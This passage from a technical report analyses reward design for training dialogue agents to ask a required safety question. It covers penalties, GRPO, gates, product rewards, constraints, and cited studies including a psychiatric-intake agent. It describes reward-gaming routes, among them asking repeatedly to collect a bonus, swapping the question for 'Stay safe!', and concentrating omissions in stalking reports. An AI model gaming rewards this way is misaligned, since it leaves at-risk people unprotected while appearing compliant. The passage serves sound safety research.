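Training, in other words, takes what the reference policy already does and multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with the reward.

Now treat a campus conversation as one choice between asking and omitting, with an average cost of 0.9 for asking. If the reference policy asks in a share a of conversations and the trained policy in a share q, the formula gives

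q/(1 − q) = a/(1 − a) · exp((λ − 0.9)/β)

Rearranging for the penalty that produces a desired coverage rate q:

λ = 0.9 + β( log[q/(1 − q)] + log[(1 − a)/a] )

With β = 1 and a target of 99%, the first logarithm is 4.6. If the reference policy asks 40% of the time, the second logarithm is 0.4 and λ must be about 5.9. If it asks 0.1% of the time, the second is 6.9 and λ must be about 12.4. The table gives the coverage rate for other penalties, with β = 1 and a perfect detector.

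| λ | Reference policy asks 40% of the time | Reference policy asks 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 0.04% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 67% | 0.3% |
| 5.9 | 99% | 13% |
| 8.2 | 99.9% | 60% |
| 12.4 | over 99.99% | 99% |

With no penalty, reinforcement learning roughly halves the coverage rate. At λ = 0.9, the threshold given earlier, the penalty only restores the agent's starting rate. In the right-hand column, the agent still hardly ever asks at λ = 2, more than twice the threshold, so a designer might wrongly give up on the penalty.

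The penalty's effect depends on its size relative to β. If β were 0.1, the two penalties needed for 99% coverage would fall to about 1.4 and 2.1. With β = 1 and the imperfect detector, they would rise to about 8.4 and 17.7, since only 70% of the penalty counts.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyses outputs that earn a reward of 1 for passing a check and 0 for failing it. For 90% of outputs to pass, β has to be about 0.23 if the original model passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. Dymetman recommends working from a target pass rate because β is hard to interpret on its own. The same approach suits a protocol. An organisation could measure how often the reference policy asks, choose a coverage rate, and calculate a starting value for λ. Constraint methods, covered in the next section, adjust λ automatically during training.

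No finite penalty gives 100% coverage under this formula. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026), a paper on an emotional support agent, includes a proof about what happens as the risk penalty grows toward infinity. Because real penalties are finite, the paper presents this proof as motivation, not as a guarantee.

A very strong penalty can also make the agent repetitive. In theory, as β shrinks, the trained policy approaches the reference policy restricted to acceptable outputs, with their relative frequencies unchanged. Dymetman argues that real language models often cannot represent that distribution, and that training then tends to produce a model that repeats a few acceptable outputs. Raising λ pushes training in much the same direction as lowering β. Stock wording for the safety question would matter little, but the rest of the conversation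 could become equally rigid.

If the reference policy never asks, a is zero, and no finite λ is enough, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. Dymetman's analysis assumes that a language model gives every sentence a nonzero probability, which is true of the model itself. But software that discards unlikely words during sampling can make the probability exactly zero.

As long as the reference rate is above zero, each tenfold drop in it adds only 2.3 to the required penalty. Even a question that the reference policy asks once in a billion conversations would need a λ of only about 26. But the formula describes the best policy, and training can only move the agent towards that policy through the responses it tries, so an agent that asks once in a billion conversations will never try the question during training and can't learn to ask it more often.

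### Groups in which no conversation contains the question

A penalty does not help GRPO when every conversation in a group omits the question. If four such campus conversations each receive a reward of 7.5, a penalty of 2 lowers all four rewards and the group average to 5.5, so the agent still has no difference to learn from. If the conversations differ in length, the agent learns to be brief, exactly as it would without the penalty.

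In the mixed group from earlier, the two conversations that skip the question now earn 5.5, while the two that include it still earn 7.0. The average is 6.25 and the standard deviation 0.75, so the conversations with the question get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, the reverse of the result without a penalty.

A penalty of 20 would also give +1 and −1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When the conversations differ in nothing else, the size of the penalty stops mattering once asking pays. (This rescaling also means that the λ values in the table above are only a rough guide for GRPO.)

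When the conversations in a group also differ in some other way, a huge penalty can leave that difference with little effect on what the agent learns. Suppose that four of eight conversations omit the question, and that one of the other four ends without a complete report. Completing the report is worth 3.2 units of advantage with λ = 2 but only 0.2 with λ = 100, so the agent learns much less from the group about completing the report when the penalty is larger.

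How often does a group contain a contrast? If the agent asks independently with probability p in each of 8 conversations, the probability is

1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸

About 98% of groups of eight conversations contain the question at least once when p = 40%, but only about 0.8% do when p = 0.1%. Larger groups help somewhat, since at p = 0.1% about 6% of groups would contain the question if each had 64 conversations, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*. When exactly one conversation in a group of eight contains the question, and nothing else differs, that conversation gets an advantage of about 2.65, so training reinforces it strongly, though there may be very few such conversations to reinforce.

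The same problem arises when the agent almost always asks. If it asks 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups contain an omission to learn from, while training that uses a reference policy pulls the agent toward that policy in every group. The last few omissions can therefore be as hard to eliminate as the first few questions were to obtain.

The 98% figure assumes that the conversations in a group are independent. An agent that always asks after some opening messages and never after others could have a coverage rate of 40% and no mixed groups. Something like this seems to have happened in an experiment by Bao, Zhang and colleagues (*Not Every User Says It All*, 2026). They trained agents to make bookings for simulated customers and replaced some of the customers' sentences with a marker for inaudible speech. If the missing sentence contained the date, the agent should ask for it again.

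To encourage such repairs, they added a bonus of 0.1 to the task reward. In one run the agent earned it for any repair move, such as asking for missing information, and in another only for a move that recovered something the marker had hidden. Both runs trained an already trained agent for 40 more steps, as did a control run with the task reward alone. Neither bonus made repairs more frequent. On 100 new tasks, success differed from the control by −1.4 to +1.8 points, all within the margin of error.

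Bao and colleagues conclude that the bonus was too sparse to teach the behaviour. Between 25% and 37% of conversations earned the broad bonus, and 11% to 15% earned the narrow one. Still, the bonus gave a signal that differed from the task reward in only 6.6% of groups in the first run and 1.9% in the second. If each conversation had independently had a 30% chance of earning the broad bonus, about 94% of groups of eight would have included some conversations that earned it and some that didn't.

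The most likely explanation is that the bonuses were clustered by group. Every conversation about the same task lost the same sentences, so either the whole group tended to need a repair or none of it did. In addition, 36% of the broad bonuses went to routine questions that the agent asked anyway after the customer's opening message. Sparsity may not fully explain the result, because the bonus was also small compared with a task reward of up to 1, and these were exploratory single runs. Still, before training with a penalty, a designer should count the groups in which only some conversations need a repair, because the average coverage rate can hide a shortage of them.

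### Getting the question into the training conversations

The most obvious remedy is to show the model examples of the question before reinforcement learning starts. The organisation takes expert conversations that lack the question, has someone add it at a suitable point, and fine-tunes the model on the result. The agent then asks more often in its practice conversations, and if the fine-tuned model also becomes the reference policy, the pull towards that policy weakens. Raising the rate at which the reference policy asks the question from 0.1% to 40% cuts the penalty needed for 99% coverage from 12.4 to 5.9.

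Demonstrations alone may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, wanted a model to ask for clarification when a question about a financial table was ambiguous, for example because the table covered two years and the user hadn't said which. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on about 1,300 example conversations containing clarifications, but in evaluation it asked for clarification in 0% of cases, ambiguous or not. After reinforcement learning, the larger version, with 7 billion parameters, asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions.

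The evaluations used the most likely output, whereas training sampled outputs at random. Some of those samples must have contained clarifications, or the reward for asking would have had nothing to reinforce. So the demonstrations probably worked despite the 0% result. To check this, a designer should sample many conversations from the model instead of looking only at its most likely replies.

A second remedy is to put an instruction in the agent's prompt during training, such as "ask whether the person is safe before you close the conversation". Prompts can change how often a model asks. When Bao and colleagues told their agent that the customer's reply might be incomplete, it asked five times as often after a masked turn, but its success rate stayed about the same. A fivefold increase from 0.1% would raise the share of groups of eight containing the question from 0.8% to almost 4%. Li and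 colleagues gave their untrained model a prompt with a fixed template for asking first and answering second, and it asked every time.

That template made the answers worse overall because most of the questions were clear, but asking every time is correct for a safety question that the protocol requires in every conversation. When a looser prompt let the model decide whether to ask, it asked for clarification on 33% of ambiguous questions and 41% of clear ones, so that prompt would be a poor starting point for a requirement of the form "ask if X".

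If the instruction stays in the prompt after training, the reference policy should get it too. If the designer removes the instruction, the agent may return to its earlier behavior. One way to avoid this is to sample conversations with the instruction and delete it from the text before the training update, so that the model learns to ask the question without it. But GRPO is designed for conversations that the current policy would plausibly have produced, so the update needs a correction for the mismatch. That correction can become unreliable when the model is very unlikely to ask the question without the instruction.

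The designer can also seed the group by inserting the safety question into one or two of its conversations and letting the agent continue from there, so that every group contains a contrast. The update has to include the inserted words, because software that trains only on what the agent wrote would reinforce the rest of the conversation but not the question. Seeding raises the same mismatch problem as deleting an instruction.

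Bao and colleagues used a similar method to diagnose their agent, though not to train it. They copied 150 partly finished conversations, each at a point where masking seemed to have removed something the task needed, and continued each copy four times under each of several conditions. Restoring the customer's original words raised the reward by 11 points. Making the agent ask the customer once to repeat themselves recovered 41% of that gain, while asking after every masked reply recovered 12%. A later check found that some of the 150 had not lost a required booking detail, and among the 105 with correct labels, asking once recovered 25%.

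A campus designer could use such copies to measure how much reward the agent loses by asking the safety question. The designer would continue each simulated conversation several times with the question and several times without it, then use the difference in average reward in place of the guessed 0.9. Separate averages for different kinds of report would also show where the loss is unusually large. The simulated reporters would have to leave as often as real ones do, which is hard to verify.

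### Paying at the end or at the moment of asking

A designer could add λ when the agent asks the question instead of subtracting λ at the end of a conversation without it. If the bonus is given only once per conversation and γ = 1, the total reward is λ higher in every conversation than under the penalty. Adding the same amount to every conversation's reward doesn't change which policy is best. It doesn't change GRPO's advantages either, because the group average also rises by λ. With basic GRPO and a perfect detector, a penalty and a bonus therefore work equally well.

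The bonus and the final penalty have different effects when one of these conditions fails. If the agent gets a bonus of 2 every time it asks, minus the usual deduction of 0.9, each repetition gives it a net reward of about 1.1. It can then increase its total reward by asking "Are you safe right now?" over and over, like the bicycle rider going in circles. A final penalty avoids this because asking twice gives no more reward than asking once. With discounting at γ = 0.95, a penalty six turns away also counts for about 74% of its size, while a bonus counts in full when the agent asks.

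A bonus helps most in methods that credit each turn separately, because the reward then goes to the safety question and not also to the greeting and goodbye. Bao and colleagues get a similar effect without a bonus for asking. Their method compares turns from different conversations that have reached the same situation, such as having the same booking details filled in, and gives extra credit to turns that led to better outcomes. With masked customers, it raised their smaller model's success rate on booking tasks to 76.8%, from 72.0% under GRPO. On the campus line, the method would compare turns where the agent has a complete report but has not yet asked about safety. Some agents would ask and others would close the conversation, so a final penalty would count directly against closing.

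In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) combine a reward given when the agent asks with one given at the end. Their benchmark, HiL-Bench, takes programming and database tasks and removes or muddles three to five pieces of information in each. The agent can recover this information only by asking a simulated colleague. Given all the information, leading models of early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, they solved 5% to 39%.

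For training, each question that targets one of the gaps earns +0.3, and each irrelevant or repeated question costs 0.1. At the end, the agent also receives the share of gaps it asked about. In a task with four gaps, a useful question is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and asking pays whenever the chance of hitting a new gap is above about 15%. The charge for repeats removes the incentive to ask the same thing in circles. (The final reward also has a condition that pays nothing if the agent finds no gaps, supposedly to stop it from never asking. This changes nothing, because the share is already zero in that case.)

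Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 120 tasks in each field and tested it on 30 others. After training, the model asked about a larger share of the gaps, and a larger share of its questions were relevant. It also solved more tasks, although the published reward gives no credit for solving them. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on programming tasks, and vice versa. This is encouraging for rewarding questions directly, but they did not test the two parts of the reward separately, so the result doesn't show whether rewarding a question when it is asked works better than rewarding it at the end.

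Li and colleagues test a final reward in isolation. When a question is ambiguous, their method, CIGAsk, adds 0.30 at the end if the agent asked for clarification and subtracts 0.30 if it did not. When the question is clear, it subtracts 0.30 if the agent asked and adds nothing if it did not. The difference of 0.60 on ambiguous questions acts like a penalty of λ = 0.6 for failing to ask, in a system where a perfect answer receives a reward of 1.

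CIGAsk also pays for the information in the user's reply. A frozen copy of the original model estimates how likely the correct answer is with the reply and without it, and the clarifying question earns more if the reply made the correct answer more likely. Removing each part from the larger model gave these results:

| Rewards in addition to answer quality | Asks on ambiguous questions | Asks on clear questions |
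|---|---|---|
| Final payment and information reward | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Final payment only | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Information reward only | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The agent asks questions mostly because of the final reward. The information reward mainly makes the questions more useful. It would be close to zero for a safety question, because most reporters will presumably answer that they are safe, which adds nothing to the report.

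Li and colleagues tried other sizes for the final reward. The agent asked on 68.1% of ambiguous questions at 0.1, 87.3% at 0.3, and 78.9% at 0.5. The reference-policy formula predicts a steady rise, so it doesn't explain the drop at 0.5. The larger final reward may have outweighed the reward for good answers, as in the calculation with λ = 100. The drop may also be chance, since each figure comes from a single training run.

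HiL-Bench and CIGAsk both give the agent an easier problem than a safety question does, because a clarification helps the agent finish its task. Even CIGAsk's reward for answer quality alone therefore gives it some reason to ask. On the campus line, the safety question only lowers the original reward, so the penalty is the agent's only reason to ask it. CIGAsk also relies on labels that mark each training question as ambiguous or clear. An organisation needs no such labels for a requirement that applies to every conversation, but for "ask if X" it has to know whether X was true, including in conversations where nobody found out.

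## Making the requirement a gate or a constraint

A subtracted penalty lowers the agent's reward for leaving out the safety question, but a good result elsewhere in the conversation can make up for the loss. On the campus line with λ = 2, a complete report without the question still earns 5.5. A designer who doesn't want this trade-off can withhold the whole reward when the question is missing, multiply the reward by a safety score, or limit how often omissions may happen. These alternatives still act through training, so none of them can stop an omission during a live conversation the way a gate on the agent's actions could.

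### Paying only when the agent has asked

A reward gate withholds the reward from any conversation that fails the requirement:

r′ = r if the agent asked the safety question

r′ = 0 otherwise

If a conversation without the question earns 7.5 on average before the gate is applied, a policy that always asks earns about 6.6 and a policy that never asks earns 0. The designer doesn't need to know that asking lowers the average reward by 0.9. The gate also works even with a poor detector. With the earlier error rates (20% of omissions missed, 10% false alarms), asking earns 0.9 × 6.6 ≈ 5.9 and omitting the question earns 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5.

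In effect, the gate subtracts whatever the conversation would have earned. When that amount is negative, the gate wrongly raises the reward, as the last row of this table shows.

| Conversation | Original reward | Penalty, λ = 2 | Gate on the whole reward | Gate on the 10 report points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked, report complete, 6 turns | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Omitted, report complete, 5 turns | 7.5 | 5.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
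| Asked, report incomplete, 4 turns | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Omitted, report incomplete, 3 turns | −1.5 | −3.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

If the gate applies to the whole reward, skipping the required question also cancels the deduction for turns, so skipping becomes the better choice once a report seems unlikely to be completed. Gating only the 10 points for the report avoids this. Asking is then worthwhile as long as the agent still has more than a 5% chance of completing the report afterwards, since 5% of 10 points offsets the deduction for the extra turn. The agent would therefore ask the reporter in hiding who has a 30% chance of breaking off the conversation, whereas a penalty of 1.5 points for skipping the question would teach it not to ask.

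But if the reporter has already stopped giving details, the agent has no report points to lose, so asking only lowers its reward by half a point. A subtracted penalty would still apply to that conversation. The gate is weak here, because someone who can't finish a report may well be in trouble.

Gating the whole reward also discards information about report quality. If every conversation in a GRPO group omits the question, all of them earn 0 and the agent learns nothing from the group. A subtracted penalty would still let it learn which of those conversations produced better reports.

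*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compared gates with several kinds of penalty. The agents operated simulated apps or moved through a grid. They had to finish each task within a stated budget of steps, tool calls or words, and going over it counted as a violation. A plain gate gave a reward of 1 for success within the budget and 0 otherwise. Another version gave −1 for any violation, whether or not the agent completed the task.

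For each budget, Lamb and colleagues took the best success rate among ten reward designs and measured how far each design fell short of it. The plain gate fell short by 3.3 percentage points on average and the version with −1 by 6.0 points. However, the version with −1 generally kept to the budget most often. Under the plain gate, an agent that expects to fail anyway has no reason to avoid a violation, which is the same problem as the lost report. A campus designer could fix it by giving every omission a reward of −5, though the budget results suggest that the agent might then complete fewer reports. (Most of these comparisons rest on one training run per design.)

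### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

A product works like a gate that can be partly open. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI used one to train GPT-5. Earlier models learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it. In safe-completion training, one grader scores the reply's helpfulness h and another its safety s, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

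r = h × s

A reply that severely violates the safety policy gets s = 0 and earns no reward, however helpful it is. A reply with a minor violation loses part of the reward. The helpfulness grader also gives credit for useful alternatives and clear explanations, so that h doesn't fall to zero when the model has to decline. Learn-to-Ask, the pharmacy method, likewise multiplies its question grade by its score for the stopping decision.

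OpenAI tested the approach on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Compared with a model that differed only in its safety training, the new model gave safer replies when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe replies otherwise. Its safe replies to malicious prompts were also more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Human reviewers compared the two models on prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's replies as safe, against 87% of the other model's, and found the new model's reply more helpful 53% of the time, against 30% for the other model. The experiment doesn't show whether multiplying by s works better than subtracting a penalty, because the other model had learned to refuse and the new training also changed the supervised examples.

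On the campus line, dividing the original reward by 10 gives an h of about 0.75 without the safety question and 0.66 with it. If s is 1 for asking and 0 for omitting the question, the product is a gate. It differs from a gate when the grader gives partial credit. Suppose the agent ends its last message with "Stay safe!" instead of asking, and the grader scores this 0.9. The product is then 0.675, slightly more than the 0.66 for asking, so the agent learns to write "Stay safe!" instead of asking the question.

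When the reward is the product of helpfulness and safety, the action with the smaller percentage loss scores higher. Asking lowers helpfulness by 12% and the substitute lowers safety by only 10%, so the substitute earns the higher reward. If the designer instead subtracted a penalty of λ(1 − s), a large enough λ would reverse this result. The plain product has no comparable weight to adjust.

Orme, Yu and Tan (2026), in *SafeCtrl-RL*, add adjustable exponents and a threshold. With q for the quality of a reply and s for its safety, the reward is

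r = q^(αβ) × s^((1−α)β) if every critical safety score reaches a threshold, such as 0.8

r = 0 otherwise

They use α = 0.6 and β = 10, so the formula becomes q⁶s⁴. A reply with q = 0.9 and s = 0.6 would earn only 0.07 even without the threshold. But "Stay safe!" still earns more (0.75⁶ × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.12) than asking does (0.66⁶ ≈ 0.08), and its s of 0.9 passes the threshold. Lowering α to 0.4 or raising the threshold to 0.95 would make asking the better choice. Changing β would not, because raising the whole product to a different power doesn't change which of two replies earns more.

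SafeCtrl-RL trains a separate agent, rather than the dialogue model, to choose among 11 ways of rewriting the model's instructions. The model tries again until its reply's score reaches a threshold or it runs out of attempts. Across four small models and 600 harmful prompts, the average score rose from 0.305 to 0.818. Using the best single rewriting strategy every time reached 0.807, so learning to choose added little to the final score, though it reduced the number of attempts. The score also uses the same reward formula that the agent was trained on. Orme and colleagues compared rewriting strategies and values of α and β, but those comparisons don't show how much the threshold contributed.

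### Setting a permitted omission rate

A constraint keeps the requirement out of the score and states it as a limit:

maximize E[r] subject to P(omission) ≤ δ

With δ = 0.01, the agent may omit the safety question in at most 1% of conversations. This limit makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process, a Markov decision process with one or more costs that must stay within limits. On the campus line, the cost is 1 if the agent omits the question and 0 otherwise. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to language models, treating each next word as an action.

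The usual way to solve such a problem brings back the subtracted penalty and adjusts its size during training. The designer writes the Lagrangian

L = E[r] − λ(P(omission) − δ)

where λ is now called a Lagrange multiplier. For any fixed λ, the term λδ is a constant, so the agent trains on the same penalized reward as before. After each batch of conversations, the training program measures the omission rate p and updates the multiplier:

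λ ← max(0, λ + η(p − δ))

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the standard method, which moves λ in the direction of the violation and never lets it go below zero. So λ rises while omissions are more common than the limit allows and falls once they are rarer.

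The next table shows four updates of λ, starting from λ = 0, with δ = 1%. It uses the earlier formula for a reference policy that asks 40% of the time, with β = 1 and a perfect detector. It also assumes the agent finds the best policy for the current λ before each update.

| Update | η = 3: omission rate | η = 3: new λ | η = 10: omission rate | η = 10: new λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.7% | 2.33 | 78.7% | 7.77 |
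| 2 | 26.4% | 3.09 | 0.16% | 7.68 |
| 3 | 14.3% | 3.49 | 0.17% | 7.60 |
| 4 | 10.1% | 3.77 | 0.18% | 7.52 |

For example, the first update with η = 3 adds 3 × (0.787 − 0.01) = 2.33. Both runs approach λ = 5.9, the penalty that gives 99% coverage. The smaller step gets there slowly, while the larger step overshoots immediately and then takes roughly 40 more updates to come within 0.1 of 5.9. The return is slow because the omission rate can exceed a 1% limit by 99 percentage points but can fall below it by only one. In real training, the policy changes only a little between updates, so λ keeps rising while the agent's behavior catches up.

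The measured omission rate is also noisy. Lamb and colleagues collected 64 attempts per update for their larger model. If the true omission rate were 1%, about half of these batches would contain no omissions, and a single omission in a batch would give a measured rate of 1.6%.

### What constrained training has achieved

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) combined multipliers with GRPO in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. One of their tests resembles the campus line because its main reward favours leaving things out. They rewarded language models for short answers to school mathematics problems, while constraints required correct answers, the right format and whole numbers. For comparison, they trained the same models with GDPO, which combines several rewards without setting limits on any of them.

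At 7 billion parameters, the constrained model got 88.7% of the problems right, with answers averaging 257 tokens (word fragments). GDPO cut the answers to 127 tokens, but only 76.8% were right. At 3 billion parameters the gap was smaller, with 80.2% right under the constraints and 77.0% under GDPO. So the constraints protected correctness from the pressure to be brief, most clearly in the largest model, where that pressure had reduced correctness most.

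To get this result, they had to change how GRPO computes its advantages. In the mixed campus group, penalties of 2 and 20 gave the same advantages of +1 and −1, so moving a multiplier between those values would accomplish nothing. When there are several constraints, dividing by a shared standard deviation also means that raising one multiplier changes the weight of the others. Girgis and colleagues instead standardize the reward and each constraint separately, then combine them using weights that add up to 1. With a single constraint, the advantage is

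A = λ_R Z_R − λ_C Z_C

where Z_R is the standardized reward and Z_C the standardized omission cost. In the campus group, each conversation without the question has +1 for both. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, its advantage is −0.2; with 0.1 and 0.9, it is −0.8. Raising the weight on the constraint now strengthens the pressure to ask.

A second test compared a constraint with a gate. The model planned a car's path from camera images, and the standard driving score drops to zero if the plan breaks any of four rules, such as staying on the road. Training on that score lowered it from 0.651 to 0.612 on real scenes. Girgis and colleagues attribute the drop to the gate, which they say removes the learning signal whenever the plan breaks a rule. When they instead used constraints requiring 99% compliance with three of the rules, the score rose to 0.774. Even with GRPO's ordinary normalization, constrained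 training reached 0.743. The constrained model still missed its targets for staying on the road, which it did in 92.8% of real scenes, and for not causing a collision, which it managed in 95.7%.

Lamb and colleagues found the opposite order. Their learned multiplier, with a 5% limit on violations, fell 7.5 points short of the best success rate, while the plain gate fell 3.3 points short. Adding a second penalty that grew with the size of the overspend reduced the shortfall to 2.9 points, the smallest of any design. That second penalty can't be used for a missing question, because a missing question has no size to measure.

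One likely reason for the disagreement is that the budget gate had a single condition, whereas the driving gate had four, and failing any one of them could eliminate the reward. The campus protocol has one condition that the agent can easily meet, which favours a gate. A protocol with ten required questions would be closer to the driving case.

### What the designer still has to choose

A designer who sets a constraint still chooses the penalty indirectly, because the permitted rate of omissions determines it. In the example, a 1% limit leads to λ = 5.9 and a 0.1% limit to λ = 8.2. The rate is easier for an organisation to discuss than the penalty. If the organisation takes "always" literally and sets the permitted rate δ to 0, the multiplier λ can never fall, and every omission in training raises it.

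Designers can cap the multiplier, but choosing the cap still means choosing a penalty. Lamb and colleagues set theirs so that a success over budget would never score below a failure within it. On the campus line, the equivalent rule would be that a complete report without the question (7.5) must not score below a conversation with the question and no report (−2), which gives a cap of 9.5. With a cap, the omission rate can stay above the limit indefinitely, and Lamb and colleagues do not claim that their method meets its target.

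In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) return to a penalty with a fixed weight, λ, and apply it only to the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. For rewards between 0 and R_max, they prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε. With rewards up to 10 and a tolerance of one percentage point, this guarantee requires λ to be at least 1,000. They use a moderate value in training, so the guarantee doesn't cover the models they train.

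A limit on the average also does not control which conversations contain the omissions. Suppose that 95% of campus reports concern theft and 5% concern stalking. An agent that always asks about safety after a theft but skips the question in 20% of stalking reports has an omission rate of exactly 1%. Training will tend to put the permitted omissions where asking reduces the reward most, such as in conversations with reporters who seem likely to break off. A separate limit for each type of report addresses this problem. Lamb and colleagues set one for each budget, so that good behaviour under generous budgets could not make up for violations under tight ones. But each type then needs enough conversations for a usable estimate of its omission rate.

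Graded safety scores make the averaging problem worse. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give an example of two replies with harm scores of −10 and 5, where anything above 0 is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint although half of its replies are unsafe. They also trained a model that began in roughly this condition. The average constraint made it no safer, but counting only the positive scores reduced the number of unsafe replies. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, instead limit the share of examples that get worse by more than a set amount. An omission rate is already a share, so it avoids this problem as long as the detector outputs only yes or no.

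Meeting the limit in training doesn't guarantee meeting it afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) makes this criticism of Safe RLHF, a well-known method that limits the average harm score, and proposes constraints that hold with a stated probability. An organisation can also test the finished agent itself. If the agent asks the question in all of 300 fresh test conversations, the organisation can be about 95% confident that the omission rate is below 1%, provided that the test reporters behave like real ones.

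The multiplier also depends on what the detector reports. With a miss rate of m and a false-alarm rate of f, a true omission rate of p appears as

(1 − m)p + f(1 − p)

With m = 0.2 and f = 0.1, an agent that always asks still appears to omit the question in 10% of conversations. The multiplier then keeps rising towards its cap, or indefinitely if it has no cap. Such false alarms are a practical concern. Pandit and colleagues found that the harm detector in Safe RLHF reacts to keywords, and that it labelled a reply unsafe when the reply warned the user against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information).

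A designer who knows both error rates can correct the limit. A true rate of 1% would appear as 10.7%, so the designer would set δ to 10.7%. This correction leaves little room for error. If the false-alarm rate were really 11%, even an agent that always asked would exceed the limit.

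## Results of penalties in counselling and psychiatric intake

Two studies from 2026 used safety penalties to train agents for mental health conversations. One trained an agent to interview psychiatric patients, and the other trained a counselling agent to recognise and respond to people in crisis. Both agents improved, but the interviewer still left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of its test interviews. Only the counselling study also trained a version of its agent without the safety reward, so it gives better evidence of the effect of such a reward, although its task differed somewhat from asking a required question.

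### The psychiatric interviewer and its reward

Schmidgall and colleagues used GRPO to train Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller language models. The agent interviewed simulated patients by text, then submitted a ranked list of diagnoses and a treatment plan. Another Gemini model played the patients and updated each patient's mood and openness before every reply, so a brusque interviewer could get a different answer to the same question.

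They compared the trained agent with the base model, the same language model before this training. Both had the same prompt, with instructions to take a structured history, ask one question at a time, screen for safety and escalate emergencies. The base model's results therefore show what these instructions achieved without further training.

The training reward was

R = 3C − F₁ − F₂ − E

where C is a clinical score from 0 to 1, F₁ and F₂ are penalties for two groups of failures, and E covers technical errors and overlong interviews. R could not go below −6 or above 3.

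The first group covers recommending a contraindicated treatment, meaning one that is unsafe for this patient (3.0); inventing facts (2.0); announcing a treatment plan too early (2.0); and ending the inquiry without exploring important alternative diagnoses (2.0). The second group covers missing a red flag, meaning a warning sign of acute harm (2.0); missing a critical question (1.5); underestimating how urgently the patient needs care (1.5); and going along with an inappropriate request (2.0). Only the largest penalty in each group counts, which avoids penalising related mistakes twice but means that a missed question sometimes adds nothing to the total.

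The 1.5 penalty for missing a critical question lowers the reward as much as losing half of the clinical score, C. The same omission may reduce the reward further if it counts as ending the inquiry too early or lowers C, which includes marks for the patient's history and for risk assessment. The agent would therefore have had some incentive to ask even without the 1.5 penalty.

It is unclear how many training conversations could incur the 1.5 penalty for a missed question. Schmidgall and colleagues list missed questions among their "red-team" flags, and they describe red-team cases, in which the simulated patient tries to provoke a mistake, as anchoring the safety penalties. Those cases made up 2% of the training mixture. But the formula subtracts both groups of penalties without limiting either to a particular kind of case, and the appendix on scoring does not resolve this. If the penalty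 applied only to red-team cases, 98% of the mixture carried no direct penalty for a missed question. Much of the improvement would then have to come from something else, such as the history-taking cases, which made up 15% of the mixture and were meant to stop the agent from settling on a diagnosis too soon.

The detector was Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model from the same family. It compared each interview with a reference key for that case, so the "critical questions" differ from patient to patient, unlike a protocol's fixed question. For the training cases, a language model also wrote the key, and clinicians did not check those cases individually. The quality of the critical questions during training was therefore limited by the model that chose them.

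### Changes in omissions and other failures

Schmidgall and colleagues ran two automated tests. The first used 127 ordinary intake cases that psychiatrists had reviewed and approved. The second used 256 adversarial cases, such as a patient hiding a crisis behind a minor physical complaint or pressing for an unsafe prescription. The last column of the table shows the relative fall in each rate.

| Failure | Training penalty | Test | Base model | Trained agent | Fall |
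|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at least one critical question | 1.5 | 127 intakes | 96.9% | 60.6% | 37% |
| Missed a red flag | 2.0 | 256 adversarial cases | 10.9% | 6.2% | 43% |
| Underestimated urgency (under-triage) | 1.5 | 256 adversarial cases | 30.5% | 12.9% | 58% |
| Recommended a contraindicated treatment | 3.0 | 256 adversarial cases | 6.2% | 0.8% | 87% |
| Invented facts | 2.0 | 127 intakes | 46.5% | 3.1% | 93% |

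The figures of 60.6% and 6.2% both concern things the agent failed to ask about, but they don't conflict because they come from different cases and count different failures. The 60.6% figure counts an intake interview as a failure if it misses even one topic on the case's checklist of 7 to 12 items. The 6.2% red-flag rate counts only failures to notice or explore a sign of acute harm.

In one of the published intake cases, a 27-year-old software developer needs psychiatric clearance to return to work after sending grandiose emails to his company's executives. He is manic because of the high-dose steroids he began taking for asthma two weeks earlier. The checklist includes the steroids, his one or two hours of sleep a night, his reckless day trading and his chest symptoms. An agent that covers everything except the trading has missed a critical question, but that omission probably won't kill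 him, while missing the chest pressure might.

We can estimate what the 60.6% means for a single topic. Suppose that every case has ten required topics and that the agent covers each one independently with probability c. It then misses at least one with probability

1 − c¹⁰

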